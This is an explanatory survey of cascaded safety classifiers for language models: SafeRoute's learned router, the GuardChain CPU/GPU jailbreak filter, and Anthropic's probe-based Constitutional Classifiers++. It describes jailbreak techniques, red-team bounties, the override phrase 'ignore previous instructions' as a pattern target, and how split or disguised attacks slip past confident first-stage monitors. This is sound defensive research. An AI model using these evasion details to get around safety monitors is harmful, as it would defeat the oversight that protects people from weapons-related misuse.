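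### What the risk bound means

The paper includes a theorem about how much an imperfect router can cost:

R(router) ≤ R(perfect router) + M × √P(the two routers disagree)

R is the average cross-entropy loss of the guard model that gives the verdict, and P is the share of texts on which the trained router and the perfect one choose different models. M is the square root of the average squared difference between the two guard models' losses, so it measures how far apart those losses usually are. A router does almost as well as a perfect one if it rarely picks the wrong model, or if the two models' losses are usually very close.

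The proof uses the fact that the two routers' losses can differ only on texts where the routers disagree. On those texts, the difference is the gap between the two models' losses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then bounds the average difference by the product of the two factors.

Because of the square root, the factor shrinks slowly as the router improves. A router that disagrees with the perfect one on 16% of texts has a factor of 0.4, and halving that factor requires reducing disagreement to 4%. The bound also applies to cross-entropy loss, not F1, so it can't predict the scores in the experiments.

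Lee and colleagues argue that more training data tightens the bound, but it does so only up to a point. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved a comparable bound for learned escalation rules and split the excess loss into a part that shrinks as the training data grows and a part that remains because even the best rule of a given kind may not match the ideal one. SafeRoute's router sees only the small model's features, which may reveal little about the large model. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues also gave the router features from the large model. This improved its accuracy but made the system slower than running the large model on everything.

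### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

The obvious alternative to a trained router is to escalate whenever the small model is unsure. Lee and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy. If q is the small model's probability that a text is harmful, its entropy is

−q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when q is 50%. They escalated a text if its entropy was above 0.5, which happens when q is between about 11% and 89%.

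Uncertainty can at best show where the small model is wrong, not whether the large model would do better. On the WildGuardMix exchanges, a measure that escalated exactly the small model's 184 errors would still escalate over twice as many exchanges as necessary, because the 8B model would repeat 95 of them. Escalating those 95 would waste computation but do no other harm. Real uncertainty scores also escalate texts that the small model was uncertain about but classified correctly, and the large model may then replace a right verdict with a wrong one. They also never escalate errors that the small model makes confidently. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an extreme case in question answering, where small models had the same near-zero entropy on right and wrong answers.

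A rule that uses only a guard model's output also gets very little information when the model has two labels. The probabilities of "safe" and "harmful" add up to 1, so the output is effectively one number, and the rule must treat two texts with the same number alike. The extra network that Jitkrittum and colleagues trained also used only outputs, but their image classifiers had a hundred or more classes. SafeRoute needs the features because they can distinguish a *Hitman* question from a real request for help with a body, even if the small model gives both the same probability of harm.

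Lee and colleagues compared the methods by "routing F1", which measures how well each one finds the texts with t = 1. With IBM's Granite as the large model, SafeRoute averaged 0.540 over six test sets and plain entropy averaged 0.355. They also computed entropy after calibrating the small model's probabilities to better match how often it was right. All three calibration methods they tried lowered entropy's average, to between 0.284 and 0.332.

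Calibration made things worse, probably because the entropy threshold stayed at 0.5 while one of the methods, temperature scaling, seems to have pushed many more texts above it. With temperature scaling and Meta's 8B model as the second stage, the system took 123 seconds on the ToxicChat test set, compared with 94 for plain entropy and 149 for the 8B model alone. A different threshold might have suited the calibrated scores better, but the paper reports each method at only one threshold.

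In Lee and colleagues' results, routing by entropy alone raises the average F1 on harmful content from 0.672 to 0.739. They therefore go too far when they write that even a perfectly calibrated small model cannot reduce the error because it cannot predict which cases the larger one would get right. SafeRoute does better than entropy, but by much less than the routing scores suggest.

### Accuracy on six test sets

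The table gives the corrected F1 scores on harmful content with Meta's two models. The first three test sets contain only prompts, and the other three contain prompts with replies.

| Test set | 1B model | Entropy | SafeRoute | 8B model | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.614 |
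| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.789 | 0.858 |
| WildGuardMix exchanges | 0.670 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.709 | 0.815 |
| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.904 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.884 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.824 |

SafeRoute sends an average of 19.7% of texts to the 8B model and matches that model's average F1. It does slightly better than the 8B model on four test sets and worse on OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. The XSTest difference is about two texts out of 446, which is too small to mean much. On OpenAI Moderation, SafeRoute catches about 23 more of the 522 harmful prompts than the 8B model but also flags about 69 more harmless ones. An operator who worries mainly about missing harmful prompts might prefer SafeRoute there.

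SafeRoute still falls well short of a perfect router. It achieves a little over half of the possible improvement in average F1 over the 1B model.

It matters which kinds of error remain in a safety filter, so the next table gives the calculated errors of each kind for the 282 harmful and 1,407 harmless exchanges in WildGuardMix. It also includes a one-sided cascade, in which the 8B model rechecks only what the 1B model flags. Lee and colleagues did not test this cascade, but their figures are enough to calculate its errors.

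| Arrangement | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model alone | 95 | 89 | 0.670 |
| 8B model alone | 107 | 37 | 0.709 |
| One-sided cascade | 129 | 22 | 0.670 |
| Entropy | 104 | 38 | 0.715 |
| SafeRoute | about 100 | about 34 | 0.731 |
| Perfect router | 73 | 22 | 0.815 |

SafeRoute mostly removes false alarms here, and it misses slightly more harm than the 1B model alone. On ToxicChat it also mostly removes false alarms, which fall from about 725 to 250, while the share of harmful prompts caught rises only from 55.2% to 57.0%. This is largely because the 8B model flags fewer texts than the 1B model, so it tends to clear the texts that SafeRoute sends to it.

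The one-sided cascade would escalate only 16% of these exchanges, so it would take little extra compute. But it would miss 129 of the 282 harmful ones, because it misses whatever either model misses, and each model misses over a third of them. Llama-Guard-3-1B misses far too much to be a good first stage in a one-sided cascade, which is the best argument for SafeRoute's two-sided escalation.

Among the jailbreaks in HarmBench, SafeRoute's router and the perfect router both most often escalated PAP, an attack that uses persuasion techniques to get a model to answer. SafeRoute's router escalated GCG, a well-known automated attack, far less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the small model's training data may already have included many GCG examples. If so, the large model is most useful against attacks that are less familiar to the small one.

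### Time and escalation

On an A100 graphics processor, SafeRoute took about half as long as the 8B model alone:

| Test set | 1B model | SafeRoute | Entropy | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 11.0 s | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 50.8 s |
| ToxicChat | 32.6 s | 75.3 s | 94.1 s | 149.3 s |
| HarmBench | 10.8 s | 26.3 s | 29.1 s | 53.5 s |

SafeRoute was faster and more accurate than plain entropy on all three test sets, but it still saved only a modest amount of time for a system that escalates a fifth of its texts. The 1B model takes a little over a fifth of the 8B model's time, so the formula c₁ + e × c₂ predicts about 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 of the full time, while the measured figure was about 0.50. SafeRoute may have escalated a larger share of texts than average on these test sets, or the escalated texts may have been longer than the rest.

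The 1B model accounts for over 40% of SafeRoute's running time, so a better router can't save much more time unless the first stage also gets faster. Ordinary chatbot traffic probably contains fewer difficult texts than these test sets, which would lower the share sent to the larger model, but the paper does not measure this.

An operator could also choose a router that escalates less. When Lee and colleagues used features from layer 14 of the small model instead of layer 16, the last layer, the router escalated only 10.8% of texts and had an average F1 of 0.738. It achieved about 80% of the default router's improvement with 55% as many escalations. Its routing F1 was also higher, at 0.566 compared with 0.505, because routing F1 counts needless escalations as errors even though many of them don't change the verdict. The team kept the last layer because it gave a higher F1 on harmful content.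 The comparison is rough, since the team trained the layer-14 router only once and the default router five times.

A better guard model may help more than better routing. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a single guard model built on an 8B Llama model and trained on WildGuardMix. Its F1 is 0.889 on WildGuardMix prompts and 0.693 on ToxicChat, while even a perfect router between Meta's two models scores only 0.841 and 0.614. SafeRoute's approach could work with newer models too, but each pair would need its own trained router, since t depends on the errors of both models.

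### The formatting error and its correction

The original code made two mistakes when preparing texts for the 1B model. The training data contains prompts on their own and prompts with replies. When a batch included both kinds, the code gave each lone prompt the word "None" as its reply. It then instructed the guard model to judge this reply instead of the prompt.

About 70% of the WildGuardMix training examples are lone prompts, so most of the router's training features and labels described the small model's output on the word "None". The code formatted lone prompts correctly at test time, so the router's test inputs differed from its training inputs. The mistake also affected the data behind two of the calibrated baselines, temperature scaling and batch calibration, making them look worse than they were.

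The code also put two start tokens, which mark the beginning of the input, in front of every text for the 1B model. Removing the extra one lowered the model's average F1 from 0.680 to 0.672, mostly because of lower scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The code formatted the inputs for both 8B models correctly.

U. E Sai Pavan Vamshi Krishna reported the formatting problem. Lee and colleagues fixed both mistakes, recomputed the features and labels, retrained every router and repeated all the experiments. They also remeasured the running times on a different GPU, so the old and new times are not comparable.

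The main conclusions held, and SafeRoute now has the highest routing F1 on all six test sets with either large model. In the conference paper, plain entropy had beaten it on OpenAI Moderation, 0.417 to 0.350. However, with Granite as the large model, SafeRoute's lead over two of the three calibrated baselines is smaller than before, though still wide. Temperature scaling rose from 0.198 to 0.284 and batch calibration from 0.242 to 0.332, while SafeRoute rose from 0.527 to 0.540.

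Layers 12 and 14 now have a higher routing F1 than the last layer, which had looked like the best source of features.

The large error in the training data made surprisingly little difference, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why. Anyone citing the results should still use the corrected version, because the conference paper predates the correction by well over a year.

SafeRoute sets aside 10% of the training data to tune the router, but the code doesn't record which paraphrases belong to which example. An example can therefore be in the training data while its paraphrases are in the tuning data. A router that had memorized its examples could still do well on the tuning data, so the tuning data might not reveal overfitting. The six test sets played no part in training or tuning.

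## GuardChain: word patterns, a CPU classifier and a GPU model

SafeRoute runs a billion-parameter model on every text, which in practice requires a graphics processor (GPU). GuardChain, a cascade from Majhi and colleagues, is designed to classify most prompts on an ordinary processor (CPU) and use the GPU only for the uncertain ones. It is mainly meant to detect jailbreaks.

### Three stages and three verdicts

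Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it to the next stage. The first stage uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that match specific phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

The second stage counts words, word pairs or short runs of characters, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the training data. A classifier then turns the weighted counts into a score, and the team tried two main kinds. A support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while LightGBM adds up the outputs of up to 2,000 small decision trees.

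The third stage is Mamba-130M, a small language model that the team fine-tuned. It reads a text token by token and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It still needs a GPU, because one prompt takes 1.7 seconds on a CPU and 24 milliseconds on an A100. A longer version of GuardChain adds IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian for the few prompts that Mamba leaves undecided.

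If s is the second stage's probability that a prompt is an attack, the prompt goes to the GPU when

|s − 0.5| < 0.15

which means a score between 0.35 and 0.65. This is two-sided escalation by confidence.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a retired burglar and explain how to open a neighbor's door. No pattern matches, so the first stage escalates the prompt. LightGBM scores it 0.58, which is on the "attack" side but inside the band, so the prompt goes to Mamba, which blocks it. LightGBM would have blocked the prompt at 0.90 and allowed it at 0.10, without passing it to Mamba in either case.

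The jailbreak tests cover prompts only. To screen replies, an operator would have to train the classifiers on labeled replies, because the phrases that identify a jailbreak prompt rarely appear in the answer. The operator would also have to reset the thresholds and the band, and check streamed replies repeatedly. The team's separate classifiers for hate speech, toxic language and personal information would probably be easier to adapt. Personal information is the easiest of these to detect, and a simple classifier with only 100 word features had an F1 of 0.988.

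### Familiar prompts

Majhi and colleagues pooled nine public collections and removed duplicates, which left 43,523 texts. For the first test, they split the data at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same sources. The test set has 5,924 prompts, 3,168 of them attacks.

| Arrangement | F1 | Share reaching a GPU | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM alone | 0.964 | none | $0.17 |
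| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | none | $2.77 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | all | $6.80 |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | all | $13.54 |
| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | about 0.91 | 1.9% | about $2.40 |
| The same with Granite Guardian | 0.912 | 1.9% | about $2.50 |

The last two costs are calculated from the single-model costs and the share of prompts that reached each stage. All the costs are rough, because the team combined running times from its own servers with Amazon's list prices. For Mamba, the team used running times from an A100 but the price of a machine with a slower GPU.

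The full chain does worse than LightGBM alone because of the word patterns. Without the patterns, LightGBM and Mamba together had an F1 of 0.971, with a slightly narrower band. The patterns classified 1,051 of the test prompts, and the drop in F1 implies between 320 and 390 extra errors, so the patterns must have misclassified about a third of those prompts.

The chain averages 33 milliseconds per prompt, longer than Mamba alone, because LightGBM is slow for a CPU classifier. The SVM takes 3.4 milliseconds. On familiar prompts, the SVM alone is also more accurate and cheaper to run than the whole chain.

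### Unfamiliar prompts and confident errors

For the second test, the team trained the CPU classifiers on four of the collections and tested them on the other five. This test set has 3,196 attacks but only 100 harmless prompts.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught (of 3,196) | Harmless flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 889 | 3 | 0.435 |
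| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 |
| The same with Granite Guardian | 1,287 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | 42 | 0.981 |
| Flagging everything | 3,196 | 100 | 0.985 |

With a GPU stage, about 20% of the prompts fall inside the band and go to Mamba, which catches another 397 attacks, but 1,910 still get through. Mamba misses only about 80 attacks when it classifies the whole test set, so at least 1,830 of the 1,910 must never have reached it. The chain allowed them because LightGBM classified them as harmless with high confidence.

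The cause is how the second stage represents text. A word that never appeared in training adds nothing to the score, however alarming it is. The score then depends on the ordinary words, which appeared mostly in harmless prompts when LightGBM was trained, so it is low and far from the band. Such a score is based on very little evidence, but it looks the same as the score for a prompt similar to the training data. Adding Granite Guardian at the end caught only one more attack.

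Escalating a fifth of the traffic also raises the cost to about $4.13 per million prompts ($2.77 + 0.20 × $6.80). The paper's blended figure of $3.58 leaves out the CPU cost of the escalated prompts.

Most of the gap between Mamba and LightGBM in the table may come from what each model had already seen, although Majhi and colleagues more or less read it as proof that Mamba copes with new attacks and LightGBM doesn't. The two models probably had different training data. The team trained the fine-tuned Gemma model on the random split of the pooled data, which includes the five "held-out" collections, and its F1 on those collections was 0.997. Mamba's jailbreak training seems to have used the same pool. In a later experiment, a LightGBM that had apparently also trained on the random split had an F1 of 0.991 on the unfamiliar set, higher than Mamba's. The confident errors are real, but the test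 can't show that a GPU model with the same gaps in its training would have avoided them.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers detect attacks less reliably when the prompts come from sources missing from their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets, then retrained them with one source left out at a time. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) was 0.996 on prompts from the training sources and 0.912 on prompts from the source left out. When that source was HarmBench, the probe caught only 42.8% of its prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing features that identify a dataset, and none came close to closing the gap.

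The comparisons with off-the-shelf models also need care. Majhi and colleagues report that Llama-Guard-3-1B caught nothing on any of their jailbreak tests. They say this is because its categories don't cover tricks like "ignore previous instructions", whose wording isn't harmful in itself. That may explain the result on the familiar set, but the unfamiliar set includes AdvBench and HarmBench, which are full of direct harmful requests. Fomin found that Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of requests like these. A setup error seems more likely than a true score of zero, although Majhi and colleagues specifically deny a parsing error.

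### Disguised text and the width of the band

The third test uses prompts whose characters the team altered, so that a program that counts words no longer recognizes many of the words. LightGBM's F1 on this set is about 0.95 in the main results and 0.35 in two later experiments. The difference is again probably due to training, since the main result comes from a classifier trained on disguised examples and the later ones apparently come from a classifier trained on normal text. With the classifier trained on disguised examples, the full chain had an F1 of 0.941 and took 40 milliseconds per prompt.

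The later experiments are more useful for judging the band because they test disguises that are new to the first classifier. The team varied how close to 0.5 a prompt's score must be for the prompt to escalate. The share of attacks missed can be calculated from the published F1 and precision.

| Distance from 0.5 | LightGBM: escalated | LightGBM: attacks missed | SVM: escalated | SVM: attacks missed |
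|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 66% |
| 0.15 (default) | 11.3% | 72% | 19.3% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 65% | 35.9% | 42% |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 51% | 54.6% | 26% |

Mamba alone misses about 6% of these attacks. Even with the widest band, which sends a third of the prompts to the GPU, the LightGBM version misses far more. The SVM is a better first classifier for these attacks, partly because it escalates more prompts. It also does better at a similar escalation rate. When each version sends about 35% of prompts to the GPU, the SVM version misses 42% of the attacks and the LightGBM version misses 51%. LightGBM was slightly better on familiar prompts, so an operator who chose between them on that test would pick the one that is worse at catching disguised attacks.

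Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed the full chain's F1 on familiar prompts (0.911 to 0.912) but raised it from 0.478 to 0.573 on the unfamiliar set. An operator who tunes the band on familiar data would therefore see no reason to accept the extra computation of a wide one.

A fixed width can also make too many texts escalate. For toxic language, the team had tuned LightGBM's threshold down to 0.15 and centered the band there, so the 99.5% of texts that scored from 0 to 0.30 all escalated. Mamba also detects toxicity poorly, with an F1 of 0.301 against 0.603 for the SVM, because its training on jailbreaks had partly overwritten what it learned earlier.

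### Proposed remedies

Majhi and colleagues recommend using the GPU more freely where unfamiliar traffic is common, and the results with wider bands support this. They also want a separate band for each task.

GuardChain also tests a learned router like SafeRoute's, which uses LightGBM's score and five simple features such as the prompt's length. On familiar prompts, the router escalated only 1.1% and had an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed band. On disguised text, its F1 was 0.314, worse than LightGBM with almost no escalation. The router had learned from familiar prompts to rely on LightGBM's confidence, which is misleading on disguised ones.

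Two further ideas are untested: training the router on disguised examples, and widening the band when a prompt contains many unknown word fragments. The second addresses the cause directly and would require almost no computation, but it would probably help less with a plain harmful request in common words. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a later cascade that runs partly on a CPU, calibrates its first stage's probabilities on validation data before using them to decide what to escalate. This should help with ordinary overconfidence, but attacks unlike the validation data could still get past it.

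### Other filters that run without a GPU

Word-count classifiers can also flag harmless prompts that look dangerous, which GuardChain's tests barely measure because the unfamiliar set has only 100 harmless prompts. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained several small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B and tested them on 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they look dangerous. A word-count classifier took about 1 millisecond and flagged 25.2% of them. DistilBERT, a compact language model for classifying text, took 24 milliseconds on a desktop CPU and flagged 10.3%, while Llama Guard flagged 4.8%. DistilBERT also caught slightly more harmful prompts than Llama Guard, 77.1% against 73.6%. It takes about as long on a CPU as Mamba does on an A100, so it looks like a reasonable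 candidate for GuardChain's middle stage.

High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) report 93.4% accuracy for a similar SVM, but it blocks 13% of harmless prompts. They count "harmless" as the positive class, so the SVM's sensitivity of 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts it allows, and its specificity of 96.5% is the share of attacks it blocks. They misread the specificity as evidence that the SVM rarely blocks harmless prompts.

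LionGuard 2, which the Singapore government uses to check both prompts and replies, uses embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even when they share few words. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, took embeddings of 26,207 texts from a multilingual OpenAI model and used them to train a classifier with only 0.85 million parameters. Retraining takes about a minute on a CPU. On a test in Singlish, the local mix of English, Chinese, Malay and other languages, its F1 was 88.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best of the other systems. Random misspellings and changes of case and punctuation lowered its F1 by only 1.5 points. These changes are milder than deliberate disguise, but they would make a classifier based on word counts less accurate.

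The small classifier needs an embedding step, however, which handles about 250 tokens a second, so a 100-token prompt takes around 0.4 seconds, over ten times GuardChain's average. This step also makes the filter depend on a closed model that OpenAI could change. The training data mattered even more than the embeddings. The same design had an average F1 of 80.3% when Tan and colleagues trained it only on Singaporean comments, and 45.3% when they used only public English datasets.

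## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

GuardChain's CPU classifiers need little compute because they only count words. Anthropic found a first stage that needs even less compute and uses much more information. It reads the activations of the model it guards, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues released the design in January 2026 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their paper compares four systems that protect Claude, Anthropic's chat model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid people to attack each system.

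### The first generation

Sharma and colleagues described two classifiers in 2025, one for the prompt and one for the reply. The reply classifier does not receive the prompt. After every token, it estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Both classifiers are Claude models fine-tuned on synthetic data generated from a constitution.

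The best-known results for this generation come from two versions. The first was a prototype that outsiders attacked for two months. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. Participants spent over 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many requests for a real product.

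The second version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It also raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the first generation (2025) notes that this increase was not statistically significant. When the team used the same methods for all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

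Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. By the end four participants had, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough.

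### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Further testing showed that the two classifiers shared a weakness. Some attacks split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, and others disguised the reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Government experts found attacks of both kinds. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability.

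These attacks make the model less accurate, because it has to work in a roundabout way. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two of the attacks, its score dropped to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two is worrying, since it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the rest of the conversation. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The team used its usual prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, to read replies as well, with no special training. The older system had used a smaller model for replies, so the new one cost 50% more to run.

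To compare the two, the team again paid people to attack them, this time using eight questions. For each question, a grading program listed the important details in an unguarded model's answer and counted how many appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

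Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000, so the older system's rate per query was 2.1 times as high (the paper's introduction gives 2.2). Four of the 13 attacks on the older system succeeded on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to develop by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

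### A cheaper classifier in front

The next system is a one-sided cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first stage is an internal model that uses about a third as much compute as the second, a newer classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own earlier tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

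The cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before.

The first stage uses about 77% of this cascade's compute, so the team had to replace the model that processes all traffic to greatly reduce the total.

### Monitors that reuse the model's own work

Anthropic had already studied a replacement for the separate guard model. A guard model processes text from scratch, even though the main model has just processed the same text and, because it is usually larger, has probably extracted more from it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried two ways of reusing the main model's work. One was an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The other was a copy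 of the main model's last layer, retrained to detect harm from the output of the layers below.

They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. For comparison, they trained four smaller models of the same family on the same data. The study covered only prompts, partly because prompts make up most of the text that Anthropic's models process. The figures below give each classifier's compute as a share of the main model's. The figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the real ones would reveal confidential details of the models.

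| Monitor | Approximate cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate model (0.6%) |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the separate models that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as the separate model that costs 25% |

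The first probe did badly because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average. The second scored every token, kept a moving average of the scores and used its highest value, so a short passage could still produce a high score. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also put these monitors in front of a full-size classifier. A cascade with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as its first stage was about as accurate as the full-size classifier alone and used less than a tenth as much compute. At some settings it was slightly more accurate, apparently because the first stage screened out more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections.

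Some of the attacks in these tests came from the first generation's bounty program, whose participants were trying to beat different classifiers. According to the study, attackers may find the weak first stage easier to fool, and probes might do worse than separate models under direct attack because they depend on the model the attacker is manipulating.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar way to save compute, in which Claude rates a conversation it has already processed.

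### How the probe scores a token

The probe in the 2026 paper has to follow a reply as the model writes it. For each token, every layer of the main model produces a long list of activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds everything up:

z = W · ψ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the joined list of activations, and the weights W and constant b are learned in training. The result z is called a logit, and the second formula turns it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98% and −4 means about 2%. A token's activations reflect the text before it, including the prompt, so the probe scores the whole exchange so far even though it reads one token's activations at a time.

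The probe takes very little compute. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so the probe has about 188,000 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 377,000 operations in total. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a guard model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

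Logits vary a lot from token to token, so during training the probe uses the average logit over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 20, the average is −2.5, and the probability of harm is only about 8%. Performance was best with windows of around 16 tokens and worse with much longer or shorter ones. In use, the probe instead keeps a moving average, which it updates with each new logit, so that it only has to store one number. The team did not try training with the moving average.

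### Training on replies that turn harmful halfway

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem for a probe that has to judge unfinished ones. Two replies might have the same harmless opening, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Because that exchange is labeled "harmful", ordinary training would raise the probe's scores on all of its tokens, including the opening. Training on the other exchange would lower the scores on the same opening, so the probe would end up scoring it at about 50%.

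Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving the tokens unequal weight in the loss. The weight of token t is

w(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all the tokens)

where z(t) is now the smoothed logit. This formula is called a softmax. The weights add up to 1, and tokens that look more harmful to the probe get far more of the total. The temperature τ controls how extreme this is. A value near 0 gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token, a very large value treats all tokens alike, and the team used 1. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the ordinary cross-entropy losses of its tokens.

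For example, take four points in a reply with smoothed logits of −4, −3, 2 and 4. The softmax gives the last point 88% of the weight, the third 12% and the first two about 0.1% together. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.80 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.79 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked correctly, scoring low at first and high once the harm begins. Equal weights would still penalize the low scores, but the softmax gives them almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the two high scores are false alarms, and the softmax makes the penalty more than twice as large as equal weights would. This suits a filter that checks a reply as the model writes it, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

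The loss still penalizes a probe that gives a harmful exchange low scores throughout. The weights always add up to 1, so if every logit were −4, the loss would be about 4.0, and training would push the scores up.

The first generation's output classifier handled the same problem by gradually switching its training from the score at each token to the highest score so far. Only the highest-scoring token then guides training, which can make training unstable. On the probe, the softmax with smoothing worked better than this method and better than either technique alone.

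### How good the probe is

The team trained the probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the available exchanges because using more did not help. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers whose work was not in the training data. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, both of which are complete language models. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other detectors, so it makes more sense as a first stage than as the sole basis for blocking.

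Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. For each pair of detectors, the team chose the weights that gave the best result on the test exchanges, so the reported success rates are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small for this pair, because equal weights were nearly as good and it's hard to overfit 7,000 exchanges by adjusting one number.

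### The final system

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange as Claude writes the reply. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score then combines both logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe's logit gets slightly more than half the weight in the final score here, whereas in IBM's cascade the second model could completely override the first. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is −0.15, which means a probability of harm of about 46%, compared with 2% from the classifier alone. If the probe's logit is only 1, the final probability drops to 22%. A strong signal from the probe can therefore keep the final probability high even when the classifier's is low, which helps if an attack evades the classifier but not the probe.

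An attack that fools the probe but not the classifier can still get through, because escalation is one-sided.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared over 99% of what the probe escalated.

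### Where the savings come from

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

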